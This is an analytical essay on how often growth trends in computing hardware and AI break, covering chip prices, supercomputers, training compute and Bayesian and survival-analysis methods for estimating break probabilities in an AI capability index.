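In a 2001 address to the American Economic Association, the economist Dale Jorgenson said that chip prices began falling faster in 1995. He attributed this to competition that had shortened the industry's product cycle from three years to two. If each generation doubles transistor density, the shorter cycle raises density growth from 26% to 41% a year, a break size of 1.5.

Prices also depend on profit margins, however. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* raises the possibility that part of the decline came from changes in Intel's margins. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel advise caution in using chip prices to judge how fast technology is advancing, even over moderately long periods.

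The US Producer Price Index may have recorded a slowdown that didn't happen, with chip prices falling rapidly from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and then barely falling. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) attributes the apparent slowdown to the index's matched-model method for microprocessors, which compares the price of the same chip in successive periods. This method works if the maker cuts the price of an old chip when a better one arrives, but during the 2000s Intel increasingly left its old prices unchanged.

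Suppose a company launches a chip every year that is 75% faster than the last one and costs the same, and never cuts the price of older chips. Buyers get 75% more performance per dollar each year, but a matched-model index shows no fall in price.

Byrne and colleagues instead built a hedonic index, which estimates how a chip's price depends on its performance and then holds performance constant. It follows the official index closely until 2004. From 2008 to 2013, prices fell by 43% a year on their index but by only 8% on the official one. At those rates, the same performance would cost 6% of its original price after five years on their index and 66% on the official one. An analyst who tested the official index for a break could find a highly significant slowdown that came mostly from Intel's pricing.

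### Supercomputers

Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) fits separate exponential curves to the speed of the 500th-ranked system before and after 2008. That speed grew by a factor of 1.91 a year before 2008 and 1.55 a year afterwards.

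Growth in the combined speed of all 500 systems slowed about five years later, and slides from TOP500 (2018) date the two turning points to June 2008 and June 2013. The total rose from 1.17 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in June 1993 to 223,000 in June 2013, or 84% a year. By November 2026 it had reached 19.57 million teraflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). That implies growth of 40% a year since 2013, so the slower regime has lasted 13 years.

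TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) described the last system as clearly on a different growth path six years after its growth slowed. The first years of slower growth coincided with a recession, and The Next Platform (2019) recounts that a permanent change looked likely only when the curve stayed flat well after the recession. The second slowdown was easier to see because the total grew by only 23% in the year to June 2014, according to TOP500 figures.

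To find the cause of the 2008 slowdown in supercomputer growth, Strohmaier and colleagues looked at new systems without special processors and separated speed per socket from the number of sockets per system. Each socket holds one processor chip. Speed per socket grew 1.45-fold a year throughout, while the number of sockets grew 1.29-fold a year until 2008 and 1.07-fold afterwards. Multiplying these rates gives total growth of 1.87-fold a year until 2008 and 1.55-fold afterwards, which nearly matches the growth of the last system on the list. The slowdown thus happened mainly because buyers stopped adding processors so quickly.

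Strohmaier later blamed the end of Dennard scaling, while TOP500 wrote in an article that there is no definitive cause. The two views are compatible if very large machines have become too expensive to run because new processors no longer save much energy.

Only 27 new systems entered the TOP500 list in November 2026, compared with an average of about 190 per edition until 2012, and the list's total performance rose by only 4.4% in six months. TOP500 denies that technology is slowing. It says AI companies are buying up memory and other components, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Anyone who used the list to forecast AI computing power would therefore see a slowdown caused by the growth of AI.

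### AI chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The break size is 0.51, meaning that the growth rate in doublings per year fell by about half. The faster regime lasted only a year and followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the series begins during a surge.

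Inflation-adjusted AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI reports no break in this trend, although progress came in spurts. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An analyst whose data ended during that move could easily mistake the gain from one product generation for a lasting acceleration.

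### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates for more than 100 milestone systems and divides their history into three eras.

| Era | Models | Doubling time (months) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
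| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The acceleration around 2010 has a break size of 3.7. Its exact date is unclear, but the growth rates barely change if the second era starts in 2012 instead.

The third era is less certain. Starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. Sevilla and colleagues chose these large-scale models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and say they are not confident in the distinction. When these models are treated as a separate group, their training compute starts much higher and grows more slowly than that of the other models. But among record-setting models alone, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

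Earlier studies had disagreed even more. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, using 15 systems. Lyzhov then added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. In early 2022, Lohn and Musser also suggested that a slowdown might have begun. But the apparent stall was a gap between two very large training runs. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

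A similar question has arisen about the period after 2024. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. But one company's choice doesn't necessarily lower the frontier. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023, the record grew about fourfold a year between the two models, at the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

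A recent slowdown would be hard to see in the average growth rate since 2020. Suppose growth was fivefold a year until the end of 2024 and 2.5-fold a year after that. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced data from the start of 2020 to late 2026 would still give about 4.4-fold a year. It is therefore unclear whether growth slowed after 2024, and developers publish too little about their training runs to tell.

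One reason to expect a later break in training-compute growth is that training runs may stop lengthening. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, whose supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity, measured in electrical power, tripled each year from 2023 to 2025 and would grow about 2.5-fold a year to 2027 if the company met its own forecast.

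### Breaks per series-year

The table combines the series and gives growth as an annual factor, so 1.4 means 40% a year. A plus sign marks a regime that was still under way when the data ended. For chip prices, the factors before and after 1995 are implied by the shorter product cycle, and the later ones are for performance per dollar.

| Series | Span | Break in growth | Yearly growth factor | Length of regimes (years) |
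|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2022 | None | 1.4 | 51+ |
| Clock speed | 1985–2024 | Slowdown, 2004 | 1.33, then 1.03 | 19, 20+ |
| Microprocessor prices | 1985–2013 | Acceleration, 1995 | 1.26, then 1.41 | 10 |
| | | Slowdown, about 2004 (disputed) | Afterwards 1.09 (official) or 1.75 (hedonic) | 9, 9+ |
| Last TOP500 system | 1993–2026 | Slowdown, 2008 | 1.9, then 1.55 | 15, 18+ |
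| TOP500 total | 1993–2026 | Slowdown, 2013 | 1.84, then 1.40 | 20, 13+ |
| New AI computing power per quarter | 2023–2026 | Slowdown, 2024 | 6, then 2.5 | 1, 3+ |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2026 | None | 1.49 | 4+ |
| Training compute | 1952–2026 | Acceleration, 2010 | 1.5, then 4 to 5 | 58, 16+ |

The series cover about 266 series-years in total and contain two accelerations and five slowdowns. The large-scale era of training compute does not count as a break in growth, because the compute used to train record-setting models kept growing at the same rate. The next table gives the rates under stricter rules, with the number of breaks in brackets.

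| Counting rule | Series-years | Accelerations per 100 series-years | Slowdowns per 100 series-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaks in the table | 266 | 0.8 (2) | 1.9 (5) |
| Without the disputed price slowdown | 266 | 0.8 (2) | 1.5 (4) |
| Also treating the TOP500 as one series with one break | 233 | 0.9 (2) | 1.3 (3) |

### Reasons to doubt the count

The count probably understates how often growth changes, because people keep long records mainly of technologies that kept improving. Moore's law, for example, is famous partly because it lasted. Suppose 100 technologies are improving, and each has a 10% chance per year of stopping. After 20 years, about 12 are still improving. An analyst who collects only those 12 would find no breaks in 240 series-years, although the true rate was 10 per 100 series-years.

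Formal datasets can have the same bias. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) began with 66 cost series, selected mainly because the data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One of those dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They tested for improvement over each full series, using data a forecaster partway through would not have had.

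Sparse data also make breaks hard to detect. The 58 years of training compute before 2010 contain only 19 models, far too few to reveal a change that lasted a few years. Leaving those years out raises the rate of slowdowns from 1.9 to 2.4 per 100 series-years. The table counts only breaks that someone has dated, so it may omit others. For example, the speed of the 500th-ranked system on the TOP500 list grew by 52% a year from June 2014 to June 2018 but by only 18% a year from then to November 2026, which may be another slowdown.

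Other problems make the count too high, or at least less informative than it looks. If Strohmaier is right about Dennard scaling, a single physical limit caused the stall in clock speed and both TOP500 slowdowns, so those three breaks are only one piece of evidence about how often such limits appear. The slowdown in new AI computing power depends on a series that starts in an exceptional year. Sixfold annual growth could hardly have lasted, so this break provides little evidence about how often ordinary regimes end.

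Analysts also chose several of the break dates by looking at the curves, without the correction for searching that Jaffe and Sherburn applied in their test of research taste. This matters little for clock speed, where the growth rate fell by more than 90% and stayed low for 20 years, but it matters more for small changes and short regimes.

### Forecasting without explicit breaks

Farmer and Lafond took a different approach. Instead of looking for breaks, they let the yearly change in cost vary at random around a fixed average:

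$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of a technology's cost, $\mu$ is the average yearly change in $y_t$, and $n_t$ is the shock in year $t$. Every shock permanently shifts the level of $y_t$, so errors accumulate, whereas in the earlier straight-line model one unusual year has no effect on later years.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they extended the average change over the last $m$ years. Apart from a correction for small samples, the expected squared error, measured in units of the yearly noise variance, is

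$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated average.

Farmer and Lafond placed themselves at every possible past date in the 53 remaining series, usually with $m$ = 5, and compared about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead with what happened. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. They therefore let each shock carry over into the next year:

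$$n_t = v_t + \theta\, v_{t-1}$$

where $v_t$ is fresh noise. With $\theta$ = 0.63, the model matched the size of the errors at nearly every horizon and the shape of their distribution.

Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain clear examples of structural breaks, and that the measured errors already include the effects of these breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to prevent useful forecasts. Two further results support this conclusion: the errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, and forecasts improved as $m$ rose to 16. If growth rates had changed often and by large amounts, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

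Forecasting cost from cumulative production instead of time does not avoid the errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time-based forecasts with Wright's law, under which cost falls as cumulative production rises. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Transistor prices show how much change the random model already allows for. They fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of data, with yearly noise of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. The model's central forecast for the next ten years is a 148-fold fall, with a 95% range from 16-fold to about 1,400-fold. If the rate of decline halved after five years, prices would still fall 42-fold, well inside the range. If the rate halved immediately, they would fall 12-fold, just outside it.

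For changes of this size, a forecaster may not need a separate break probability. But the good calibration depends on a value of $\theta$ chosen to match the forecast errors. When Farmer and Lafond estimated $\theta$ from the series themselves, the weighted average was only 0.25, and the model then predicted errors that were too small. The higher value may partly compensate for breaks that the model omits. With $m$ = 5, error in the estimated average rate of change accounts for four-fifths of the expected squared error at 20 years, which makes the effect of a break hard to detect.

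The model also assigns equal probability to unexpected accelerations and slowdowns of the same size. But at horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, and the hardware table has more slowdowns than accelerations.

An explicit break is most useful in cases like clock speed. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Their fitted relationship implies yearly noise of about 0.24 for a quantity that grows by 33% a year. A forecaster in 2004 who applied the model to the previous 19 years would have assigned a probability of only about 1% to growth as low as that of the next 20 years.

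## Estimating the chance of the next break from few past breaks

The ECI has one break in four years of data, and the hardware table has seven in 266 series-years. A forecaster can turn counts like these into the chance of a new break with survival analysis, the branch of statistics for studying the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure.

### Treating a regime as a lifetime

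The survival function $S(t)$ is the chance that a regime lasts longer than $t$ years. If $f(t)$ is the probability density of its ending at age $t$, the hazard rate at that age is

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)}, \qquad S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(u)\,du\right)$$

A constant hazard means an old trend is as likely to break in the next year as a young one. This is plausible if breaks have outside causes, such as a war, an export ban or an unrelated discovery. A rising hazard suits a trend that uses up a limited resource, as Dennard scaling used up the room to lower voltage. A falling hazard means a trend becomes less likely to break as it ages, perhaps because engineers get better at working around obstacles.

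The table compares three hazards, each giving a regime a 50% chance of lasting five years. The rising hazard is proportional to the regime's age, and the falling hazard is inversely proportional to the square root of its age.

| Chance that the regime ends within three years | New regime | Age 2.7 years | Age 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Rising hazard | 22% | 50% | 85% |
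| Falling hazard | 42% | 21% | 13% |

The ECI regime that began in April 2024 was 2.7 years old in December 2026, so its chance of ending within three years ranges from 21% to 50% depending on the shape of the hazard. The index provides almost no evidence about that shape because it covers no complete regime. The earlier regime began at an unknown date before the record starts, and the present one has not ended.

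An unfinished regime still carries information. A regime that ended at age $t$ contributes $f(t)$ to the likelihood, while one that has reached age $t$ without ending contributes $S(t)$. In the ECI data, 2.3 years passed before the break and 1.7 years after it. With a constant rate $\lambda$, the likelihood is

$$\lambda e^{-2.3\lambda} \times e^{-1.7\lambda} = \lambda e^{-4\lambda}$$

This likelihood is highest at $\lambda$ = 0.25, or one break every four years. Dropping the unfinished regime would give 1/2.3, or 0.43 breaks a year, and counting the last observation as a break would give 2/4, or 0.5.

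The age of the earlier regime when the record began matters if the hazard rises or falls, but not if it is constant. For records that begin partway through a regime, Adams and MacKay give each possible starting age a probability proportional to the chance that a regime survives beyond that age, which requires the analyst to know the survival function already.

### Updating a constant rate

The standard prior for a constant break rate is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. The likelihood of $k$ breaks in $T$ years is proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda T}$. Multiplying them gives another gamma distribution:

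$$\lambda^{a+k-1}\,e^{-(b+T)\lambda}$$

The parameters therefore act like $a$ breaks already seen over $b$ years. The posterior mean is $(a+k)/(b+T)$. Clark University's *The Poisson process* points out that this reduces to the observed rate, $k/T$, when $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

If the rate were known, the chance of no break in the next $h$ years would be $e^{-\lambda h}$. Averaging this over the posterior gives

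$$\Pr(\text{no break in } h \text{ years}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda h}\,p(\lambda \mid k, T)\,d\lambda = \left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+h}\right)^{a+k}$$

For the ECI, $k$ is 1, $T$ is 4 and $h$ is 3. With $a = b = 1$, the chance of no break is $(5/8)^2$, or 39%, so the chance of at least one is 61%. The table shows the same calculation for other priors. Its last column gives, for each prior, the prior probability of exactly one break in four years.

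| Prior | Average rate before the data | Average rate after the data | Chance of a break within three years | Prior probability of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 1 per year | 0.40 per year | 61% | 16% |
| Jeffreys: $a=0.5$, $b=0$ | None | 0.38 per year | 57% | – |
| $a=1$, $b=10$ | 1 per 10 years | 0.14 per year | 32% | 20% |
| $a=1$, $b=30$ | 1 per 30 years | 0.06 per year | 16% | 10% |

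A forecaster who chooses $a = b = 1$ expects trends in AI to break about once a year. With $b = 10$, a typical trend lasts about as long as a long business expansion, and with $b = 30$, breaks are nearly as rare as in the hardware series. The Jeffreys prior follows from the requirement that the answer should not depend on whether the analyst works with the rate or a function of it, such as its logarithm. This prior has no mean, and estimates based on it depend almost entirely on the data.

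The forecasts range from 16% to 61%, but the data provide little basis for choosing between the priors. One break in four years was only twice as probable with $b$ = 10 as with $b$ = 30, and 1.3 times as probable as with $b$ = 1. A forecaster with a mild initial preference for any of the three could reasonably keep it. More data would bring the forecasts together slowly. If another 20 years passed without a break, the prior with $b$ = 1 would still give a 20% chance of one in the following three years, twice as much as the prior with $b$ = 30.

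The bend in April 2024 may also have been noise, in which case $k$ is 0 and the chance of a break within three years falls from 61% to 38% with $a = b = 1$, and from 16% to 8% with $b = 30$. A forecaster who is 80% sure that the break was real can weight the two cases by 80% and 20%, which gives 56% with $a = b = 1$ and 14% with $b = 30$.

Many forecasters would start from a simpler method, Laplace's rule of succession. If an event hasn't happened in $n$ trials, the rule gives a chance of $1/(n+2)$ that it happens in the next one. The rule assumes that, before any data, every chance per trial between 0 and 1 is equally likely. But the forecaster has to choose how long a trial lasts, and that choice changes what the rule assumes about how often breaks happen. With yearly trials, it assumes one break every two years on average, and with monthly trials, six a year. For the ECI, yearly trials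 give a 64% chance of a break within three years and monthly trials 67%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modification to correct this dependence on trial length.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, ran into severe problems when it used Laplace's rule to estimate when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It replaced the rule with a family of update rules whose inputs include the chance of success in the first trial, a number of "virtual successes" and a starting date. It chose these inputs using common sense and comparable cases, and sometimes limited them to values that gave reasonable forecasts. Choosing $a$ and $b$ in the gamma update takes the same kind of judgment.

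The estimated rate falls with each year without a break, as in the earlier example with two possible hazards. With $a = b = 1$, three more such years lower it from 0.40 to 0.25 a year.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the estimated hazard can fall as a trend ages, even if the true hazard rises. If the hazard grows as a fixed power of age and every scale up to some maximum is equally likely, a longer past still implies a longer expected future. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for elderly people. It also fades if the forecaster is certain that the hazard exceeds some positive minimum. A forecaster who is sure that no trend in AI has a break rate below 10% a year should therefore stop extending the forecast at some point, even if the trend continues.

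### Forecasting from age alone

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. He used it to estimate humanity's total lifetime at 0.2 to 8 million years. The Copernican principle here is the assumption that the observer does not occupy a special place or moment.

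If the present is a random moment in a regime's life, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the first half, in which case the regime has at least as long ahead of it as behind it. More generally, if $t_p$ is the present age and $t_f$ the remaining life,

$$\Pr(t_f \ge Y t_p) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

In December 2026 the regime that began in April 2024 was about 2.67 years old. Three more years is 1.12 times that age, so the rule gives the regime a 47% chance of lasting at least another three years. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break, that chance ranges from 43% to 55%.

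Gott tested the rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running on the day his paper appeared. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within their 95% ranges. Of the 313 national leaders in power when the paper appeared, 94% left office within theirs. But the ranges are wide, with an upper end 1,521 times the lower. The 95% range for the remaining life of the present ECI regime is 25 days to 104 years.

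A rule can also be right about the proportion of cases but a poor guide to any one of them. Ord shows that if each person's remaining life is estimated as equal to their age, once in every year of their life, half the estimates will be too high and half too low, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. Yet the method is clearly inaccurate, since it gives a 10-year-old ten more years and an 80-year-old eighty more.

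In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) accepts that more information can narrow the range. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the 1993 paper appeared, and the rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limits and the chance of re-election narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared, which was well inside the first two ranges and one day below the upper end of the third.

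The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection. In Caves (2008), *Predicting future duration from present age*, he argues that the Copernican principle supports the rule only while the age is unknown. Once the forecaster knows the age, the chance of lasting $h$ more years is

$$\frac{S(t_p+h)}{S(t_p)}$$

This depends entirely on what the forecaster believed about lifetimes beforehand. It equals Gott's formula only if $S(t)$ is proportional to $1/t$, which means the forecaster knows of no typical lifetime. Caves therefore recommends the formula only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale.

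To make the point, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so his expected gain from the six bets was $3,000. Gott declined. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died, and he reports that he would have won every bet.

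Gott replies that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He also says he uses a prior without a time scale because he does not know the scale, though one may exist. This defence is reasonable for an unfamiliar phenomenon, but a forecast of AI progress concerns one trend whose approximate age is known. Some relevant time scales are also known, such as how long a generation of chips lasts and when Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer, which is around 2027.

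Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. A forecaster who studies the trend since April 2024 because progress had just sped up is in a similar position. Such a forecaster will tend to see the trend early in its life, so the rule will tend to underestimate how long it has left.

With a flat prior on the rate ($a$ = 1, $b$ = 0) and only the 2.67 quiet years since the break, the gamma update gives 2.67/5.67, or 47%, the same as Gott's age-based rule. If the forecaster instead uses the whole five years from December 2021, including the break in April 2024, the result is $(5/8)^2$, or 39%. This is lower because it counts the break as evidence that breaks happen, while Gott's rule uses the break only to date the start of the regime.

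Forecasts can differ even when they all assume that remaining life grows in proportion to age. In Gott's version, the median remaining life equals the age. Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician who first stated the idea clearly, set the average equal to the age instead, which lowers the chance of three more years to 22%. Ord describes a mechanism suggested by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing lasts until its robustness, which wanders at random, hits a floor. The median remaining life is then three times the age, and the chance of three more years is 69%.

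### Borrowing evidence from hardware

A single break is such weak evidence about the rate that forecasters may want to add evidence from other technologies. Adding the ECI to the hardware count gives eight breaks in 270 series-years. The four priors then give almost the same chance of a break within three years, between 8.6% and 9.4%. The strictest of the earlier counting rules leaves five hardware breaks in 233 series-years and lowers the chance to about 8%.

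The agreement comes from assuming that the ECI has the same break rate as clock speed, supercomputers and the other series. If it did, the chance of at least one break in the first four years of the index would have been 10%. The break in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that AI capability changes pace more often than hardware does.

Partial pooling is a compromise between treating all series as identical and treating the ECI alone. It assumes that every series has its own break rate and that these rates come from a common gamma distribution. If that distribution has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the estimated rate for a series with $k$ breaks in $T$ years is

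$$\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+T} = w\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-w)\,\frac{k}{T}, \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{\beta+T}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the typical rate, $\alpha/\beta$, and the series' own rate. The weight $w$ on the typical rate is large when the series is short or when rates differ little between series. The table uses the hardware average of 2.6 breaks per 100 series-years as the typical rate and shows how the ECI forecast depends on the spread of rates between series.

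| Standard deviation of rates between series | Weight on the hardware average | Chance of an ECI break within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 8% |
| Half the average | 97% | 9% |
| Equal to the average | 90% | 13% |
| Twice the average | 70% | 22% |

In principle, the data can determine the spread of break rates. The data from the eight hardware series are about three times as probable if all eight share one rate as if the standard deviation of their rates equals the average rate, and about 50 times as probable as if it is twice the average. At face value, this supports the lower forecasts. But six of the eight series have one or two breaks each, and this regularity may partly reflect which records people keep and write about. More importantly, the spread among hardware series does not show how much the break rate of an AI capability index may differ from all of theirs. Researchers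 can invent a new training method in months, whereas a new generation of chips takes years and very large investments, so there is good reason to expect AI to have a higher break rate.

### Series that break together

Pooling also assumes that the series are independent. If every pair of $n$ equally long series has a correlation $\rho$ between their numbers of breaks, the average rate is only as precise as it would be with

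$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent series. With a correlation of 0.3, eight series are worth about 2.6. The hardware series probably have some correlation of this kind, since the end of Dennard scaling may lie behind three of their seven breaks.

Measures of AI capability overlap even more, because they score many of the same models. If the 2024 accelerations in the ECI and the time horizon reflect the same event, an analyst who counts them as two breaks will greatly overestimate how precisely the rate is known. The upper end of the 95% interval for the rate is 220 times the lower end with one break, but 30 times with two independent breaks.

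Overlapping series can still help confirm a break. The time horizon makes it more believable that the ECI break was real, so it can settle whether $k$ is 0 or 1, but it cannot raise $k$ to 2.

### How many breaks would be enough

Suppose a forecaster wants a 95% interval that runs from half the estimated rate to double it. With $k$ breaks, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the requirement is

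$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{k}} \le \ln 2$$

which gives $k$ = 8. The approximation is poor for small counts, and exact intervals raise the number to 12. For an 80% interval, six would be enough.

At one break every four years, observing 12 breaks in the ECI would take 48 years of data. At the hardware rate, 12 breaks would take about 460 series-years, and the table has only 266. The seven hardware breaks give a 95% interval of 1.1 to 5.4 breaks per 100 series-years, and even that interval assumes the breaks are independent.

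Estimating the break rate to within a factor of two would still leave a wide range of forecasts. A rate of 0.25 a year gives a 53% chance of a break within three years, but half that rate gives 31% and double gives 78%. To learn whether the hazard rises or falls as a regime ages, the forecaster would also need several regimes with known beginnings and ends.

### Direction and size

The break rate gives only the chance that the growth rate changes. A forecast also needs the direction and size of the change. The ECI provides one observation of each, an acceleration with a break size of 1.85.

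If every possible share of accelerations among breaks is considered equally likely beforehand, one acceleration raises the expected share from 50% to 67%, but the 95% range is still 16% to 99%. A forecaster who first counts the two accelerations and five slowdowns in hardware would start at 33%, and the ECI break would raise this to 40%. If the next break has a 32% chance of coming within three years, the chance that it comes in that time and is a slowdown is 11% using the ECI alone and 19% with the hardware included.

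A single observed break gives no estimate of how much break sizes vary, because calculating a standard deviation around an unknown average takes at least two observations. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 describes uncertainty about the size of the 2024 break. It does not give the range of possible sizes for the next break, which could halve the pace or bring it to zero.

Even under a strong assumption, one past break gives a range for the typical break size that is too wide to be much use. Suppose the logarithm of the break size is normally distributed around zero, so that a break is as likely to double the growth rate as to halve it. One break of size 1.85 then gives a 95% interval for the standard deviation of that logarithm. At the lower end of the interval, a typical break changes the growth rate by a factor of 1.3, and at the upper end by a factor of about 300 million.

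The rate also depends on the smallest size that counts as a break. With a threshold of 1.5, the record contains one break, and with $a = b = 1$ the chance of a break within three years is 61%. With the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used, the record contains none, and the chance falls to 38%. A forecaster who takes the break rate from one source and the distribution of sizes from another therefore has to check that both use the same minimum size. If the rate counts small breaks but the sizes come only from large ones, the simulation will produce large breaks too often.

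## Setting break probabilities by judgment

Counting past breaks gave estimates from about 8% to more than 60% for the chance that the ECI's growth rate changes within three years, and gave little information about the direction or size of the change. To go further, a forecaster can ask what could cause a break and judge each cause separately.

### One cause at a time

The main candidate causes of a break in AI progress are limits on power, chips or money; a training method that stops yielding gains; a deliberate pause; and AI systems that speed up AI research. The forecaster gives each cause a yearly probability and a range for the growth rate that would follow. Yearly probabilities are easy to misjudge because they compound. For example, 5% a year becomes about 40% over ten years, and a forecaster who finds 40% too high should lower the yearly figure.

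The causes also overlap, so adding their probabilities counts some breaks twice. Suppose the forecaster's first list adds up to a 28% chance of a break each year, including 6% for an exhausted method. Half of that 6% comes from cases in which the method disappoints, investors withdraw and spending falls, and the forecaster has also counted those cases under funding. If the forecaster assigns each break only to the cause that started it, the probabilities can be added.

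| Cause that starts the break | Yearly chance, first list | Yearly chance, no overlap | New growth rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on power, chips or money | 8% | 5% | 8 to 12 |
| A method runs out | 6% | 6% | 4 to 10 |
| Deliberate pause | 4% | 4% | 0 to 4 |
| AI speeds up AI research | 10% | 10% | 20 to 40 |
| Total | 28% | 25% | |

To simplify the arithmetic, we assume breaks come at the start of a year, only the first one counts, and growth then settles in the middle of its range. The chance of three years without a break is 0.75³, or 42%. Expected growth over three years is 46 points, almost the same as the plain trend's 45, because the slowdowns and the acceleration nearly cancel. But the index falls at least 10 points short of the trend in nearly 29% of cases and exceeds it by at least 10 in 23%.

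The historical rate is a useful check on the total. A yearly chance of 25% matches the ECI's one break in four years but is more than nine times the hardware rate. A forecaster who trusts the hardware record more can scale all four probabilities down by the same factor. Totals also tend to rise as the list gets longer, because a forecaster who splits "power, chips or money" into three rows may give each row a few per cent.

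### Limits on computing power

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines whether training compute can keep growing about fourfold a year. It covers power, chip manufacturing, training data and the "latency wall", a speed limit set by unavoidable delays in the computation. It concludes that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, will likely be feasible by 2030.

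Power and chips are the tightest constraints. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that a training run in 2030 could use 1 to 5 gigawatts with a local power supply, or 2 to 45 gigawatts if spread across many sites. Chip production depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, both in short supply. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a later extrapolation in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. That much power is well above the range for a local supply, so growth at this pace may depend on linking distant sites.

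Growth that is feasible may still not happen. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that exponential growth will continue to 2030, and lists the most credible reasons growth could depart from that trend: investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research.

A forecaster who expects computing power to grow more slowly still has to work out what that does to capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations:

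$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $E$ is the compute spent on experiments. $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ measures the returns to experiments. Eventually, $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. Whitfill and colleagues also observe that the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so a break that halves the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

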